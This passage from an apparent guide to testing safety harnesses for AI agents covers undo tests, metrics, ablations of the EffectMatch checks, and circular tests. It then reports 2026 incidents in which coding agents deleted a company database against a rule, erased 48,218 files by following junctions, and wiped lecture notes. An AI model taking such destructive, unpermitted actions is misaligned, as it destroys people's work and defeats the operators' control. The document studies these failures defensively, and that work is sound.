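Each faulty run also needs two comparison runs. One is the same task without the fault, because a harness that blocks everything would pass most of these tests. The other is the same task with the fault but with the checks switched off, because the fault may do no damage anyway. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a write in 36 runs, only 9 ended in the wrong state.

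The undo test needs several versions, including one where the later edit changes the same data and one where it changes something else. Waghmare and Sufi tried an undo for a database update that restores the old value only if nobody has changed the row since. It worked in both tests without a later edit and in both tests where the later edit was to another row. When somebody had changed the same row, the undo did nothing, so the later value survived. Testers should record that outcome as preserving the later work but still needing a person to handle the recovery.

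The undo can also do more damage than the original mistake. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error. One version of the test should therefore point the undo at the wrong folder and check that the harness stops it.

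### What to count

Five measures cover most of what an operator needs to know:

- **Wrong commits:** the runs that saved a wrong result, as a share of those that would have saved one without any checks.
- **Correct work refused:** the runs that the harness stopped although the result was right, as a share of all runs with a right result.
- **Approval points per task:** how often the harness stopped to ask a person, divided by the number of tasks.
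- **Leftover changes:** the agent's changes that remain after recovery.
- **Later work preserved:** the share of other people's later edits that survive the recovery.

The last two need separate counts, because an undo can remove everything the agent changed and a colleague's work along with it.

The measured failure rate also depends on the denominator. With no checks, all nine harmful repeated writes became permanent, but reporting this as 9 of 36 runs would make an unprotected system look 75 percent safe.

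A perfect score is also weaker evidence when many of the runs are repeats. EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results on business tasks, but these came from 39 combinations of a task and a fault, each run three times. Repeating a fixed test shows that the software is consistent, but doesn't cover new situations. Even if the 39 combinations were a random sample of the faults that a harness will encounter, a true miss rate of 7 percent would produce a perfect score about 6 percent of the time (0.93³⁹ ≈ 0.06). The researchers chose the faults themselves, so the real uncertainty is larger.

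Averages can hide how often people get interrupted. Under Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility rule, ordinary runs averaged about 1.6 approval points, but only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had succeeded, or about 15 percent, would have finished without a prompt. An operator who wants agents to work overnight should also report the share of runs that finish without a prompt.

### Removing one check at a time

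A harness can pass every fault test and still contain checks that do nothing. Zhang and colleagues looked for such checks by removing parts of EffectMatch separately and repeating the tests. These are some of the results:

| Part removed | Fault | Full system | Without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the approved outcome | Extra, missing or altered changes in database tasks | Rejected all 27 | Committed all 27 |
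| Comparison with the approved outcome | Wrong results in business tasks | Rejected all 117 | Committed all 117 |
| Complete record of changes | An extra write | Rejected all 20 | Committed all 20 |
| Check on who gave the approval | An approval from an untrusted source | Rejected all 20 | Accepted all 20 |
| Link between an approval and one execution | An approval for a different execution | Rejected all 45 | Committed all 45 |
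| Link between the final permit and the inspected result | A different result swapped in after the inspection | Rejected all 20 | Committed all 20 |

The first two rows show that nothing else in EffectMatch would have caught those mismatches.

In the last row, EffectMatch inspected an invoice marked "paid" and issued a permit to save it. The researchers then substituted a version marked "cancelled". EffectMatch still confirmed that the permit was genuine, unexpired and unused, but it saved the cancelled version. Both arrangements committed all 20 clean runs, so a test without the swap would have shown no difference between them.

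In the 45 runs in the fifth row, the data was correct, and the only error was an approval that belonged to another execution. A test that checked only the final data would record no errors with or without this part of the arrangement, so a developer might conclude that the part was useless. The expected answer for each test should therefore include whether the action had a valid approval.

If removing a part changes nothing, another part may be catching the same fault, or the test may never have reached the removed part. Removing both parts together usually shows which explanation is right. A second check that catches the same fault is still worth keeping if it would work even when the first failed.

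### When the expected answers come from the rules

Waghmare and Sufi's 738 rule checks all passed, but a wrong rule would have passed too, because the expected answers come from the rules themselves. If a rule rated sending an email as having no effect, the expected answer would be "no effect", the software would return "no effect", and the check would pass.

Such checks can still find programming errors, such as software applying the wrong rule. These covered 633 different inputs, including some with missing or malformed arguments. But only a test whose correct answer is established independently of a rule can show that the rule itself is wrong. Waghmare and Sufi also ran nine previews, edits and queries and checked the files or rows afterwards. These tests covered only two groups of rules, but any of them could have shown that its rule was wrong.

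An operator can check a test suite for circularity by breaking a rule on purpose, regenerating the expected answers, and running every test again. If all the tests still pass, the expected answers come from the same rules they are meant to check.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem for twelve business tasks. They worked out the right results with separate code that never called the tools under test, and they didn't use the benchmark's own scores until EffectMatch had made its decision. The standard for their larger set of 206 tasks was less independent, because it would have included any error in the earlier clean runs.

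An independent test can also check too little. In four tasks from ToolSandbox, a public benchmark for agents that use tools, the researchers added a reminder that the user hadn't requested. Without EffectMatch, all 12 runs still passed the benchmark's checks, because the agent had achieved the requested goal. An operator who tests only whether the agent did its job will miss this kind of hidden effect.

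### Four incidents from 2026

Incidents can provide test cases that a developer wouldn't have thought of. The four incidents below were widely reported, but the surviving accounts are mostly second-hand and leave out important facts.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's written explanation, in which it said it had deleted a database volume (a unit of storage) to fix a credential mismatch and added, "you never asked me to delete anything". A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but better evidence of what it did.

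Mallett doesn't give the exact command. If the request named a volume deletion, a precondition check could have blocked it or referred it to a person. If the request contained only an identifier, the harness would also have had to look up whether the volume was in use. The type of request and the volume's status were both available before the call. The agent reportedly broke a rule against destructive actions without permission, which suggests the rule was only an instruction to the model, with no gate to enforce it.

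Mallett quotes Crane as saying three months of reservations were "gone", but also reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Crane may have been speaking before the recovery. Mallett doesn't explain how the company recovered the data or whether the agent could reach any backups. Despite the recovery, the company had a 30-hour outage, and car rental firms couldn't access their bookings.

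The September case, involving 48,218 files, is the best documented of the four, although TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer's own account of it on Reddit is no longer online. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had asked Claude Code to make repairs in a test copy and leave the original files alone, and that ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last task was to rebuild the test copy.

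Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that an existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions (links to other folders), and the agent's script followed them into the live project. The script's log lists 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy.

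The junctions were already on the disk, so a check could have worked out where each path led and refused any deletion outside the copy. Someone who read only the script and the folder name might have found nothing wrong. A dry run that only counted files would have been less useful than the path check. If it also followed the junctions, it would have reported 55,550 files in the copy, and a reviewer who didn't know the right number might have approved the deletion.

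The developer could also have used a file permission to enforce the instruction to leave the original files alone. If the agent's account had been unable to change the live folder, the script would have failed there. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without an added Linux environment, so the developer would have needed another way to restrict access.

Watching the agent wouldn't have been enough. The script ran for 103 seconds and deleted about 540 files per second, so a user who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost thousands. The agent reported the mistake only after the script had finished.

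Antipov writes that the deletion damaged the Git history, while SC Media UK calls the history unrecoverable. InternetUA reports that the index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. No other computer had a current copy. Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

This incident would make a good seventh test. A tester can create a disposable "live" folder, link to it from a disposable copy, and ask the agent to rebuild the copy. The harness passes if the copy gets rebuilt and every file in the "live" folder survives.

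**The television season, October.** Tom's Hardware reports that, according to sources of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, an AI agent with access to a production server deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge*. TV4, the broadcaster, disputes this and blames human error. Both could be partly right if a person gave an agent more access than it needed. Neither account includes the command or the agent's task, so we can't tell whether the harm was visible in the request.

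The edit was permanently lost because the backup had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again with months of work. Restoring a file from the backup before giving anyone permission to delete the edit might have revealed the problem. That test would have been just as useful if a person did the deleting.

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. Claude deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. The command Claude ran isn't known, but a harness wouldn't have needed to predict it. Renumbering pages shouldn't remove any documents, so the harness could have run the job on a private copy and rejected the result if it had fewer files than the original.

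Baude got the files back because Dropbox still had them after the agent deleted them. A second copy may not be enough, since a folder that syncs automatically can also copy a deletion. The service also has to keep old versions, preferably where the agent can't delete them.

### Were these harms visible in the request?

It is tempting to explain all four incidents in the same way, as obviously dangerous requests that became permanent because the agent could also reach the backups. The evidence supports only parts of this:

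| Incident | Where the evidence of harm was | What decided the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Probably in the request, perhaps with a lookup of the volume | Unknown, but the company recovered its data |
| 48,218 files | In the current state of the disk | The Git history was in the folder that the agent damaged, with no current copy elsewhere |
| Television season | Unknown | The backup system had failed |
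| Law professor's notes | Unknown | Dropbox still had the files |

Only the PocketOS request probably looked dangerous in itself. The case of the 48,218 files is the only one in which the agent clearly destroyed the material needed for recovery. The owners recovered the data in two cases, and in the television case a backup system failed, possibly for reasons unrelated to the agent.

The four incidents are still poor examples of harm that shows only after an action runs. In two of them, somebody could have found the danger beforehand by reading the request or checking the current state. The other two don't have enough detail to judge.

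Two smaller incidents fit the same pattern. Willison (2025) quotes a command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, that deleted most of a user's Mac. The last item is the user's home directory, so the text of the command was enough to show that it was unsafe. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes the other incident, in which one agent added 25 draft posts to a file and the agent in charge erased them with a Git command. The drafts did not appear in the command, but a check for uncommitted changes should have revealed them.

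### Why published incidents are a biased sample

These reports include no clear cases of harm that showed up late, but such harms may not be rare. People report the accidents they notice, and missing files are hard to overlook. Even so, deletions can go unnoticed for a while. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking a coding agent to remove unnecessary files from a project. The user realized the agent was deleting files across the whole drive only when permission errors appeared, and lost about 700 GB.

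A wrong refund or an unapproved notification may never cause an error. If an agent sends a customer's address to the wrong person, the customer may not find out, and the company has reasons not to publicize it. In such cases, the harm is also most likely to come from a hidden effect or somebody else's reaction.

Journalists then choose which of the reported accidents to cover. The headlines about PocketOS, the 48,218 files and the law professor's notes all feature an agent that apologizes or confesses, which makes a better story than a wrong number in an accounts table. Claude appears in many of these reports, but that may partly reflect how many people use it for coding. Nobody can use the reports to compare the products' safety without knowing how many commands each one runs.

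The reports also leave out deletions that a check stopped. An operator can't use the reports to estimate how often a check works or whether backups usually save the data.

A random audit of the operator's own agents would give a fairer sample. Each month, a reviewer could pick 200 completed actions at random and compare what they changed with what the company had approved. The comparison has to include changes that the request didn't mention. If all 200 were fine, the true error rate would probably be below about 1.5 percent, since a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. Payments and outgoing messages need a second check a few weeks later, when suppliers have had time to deliver and recipients to complain.
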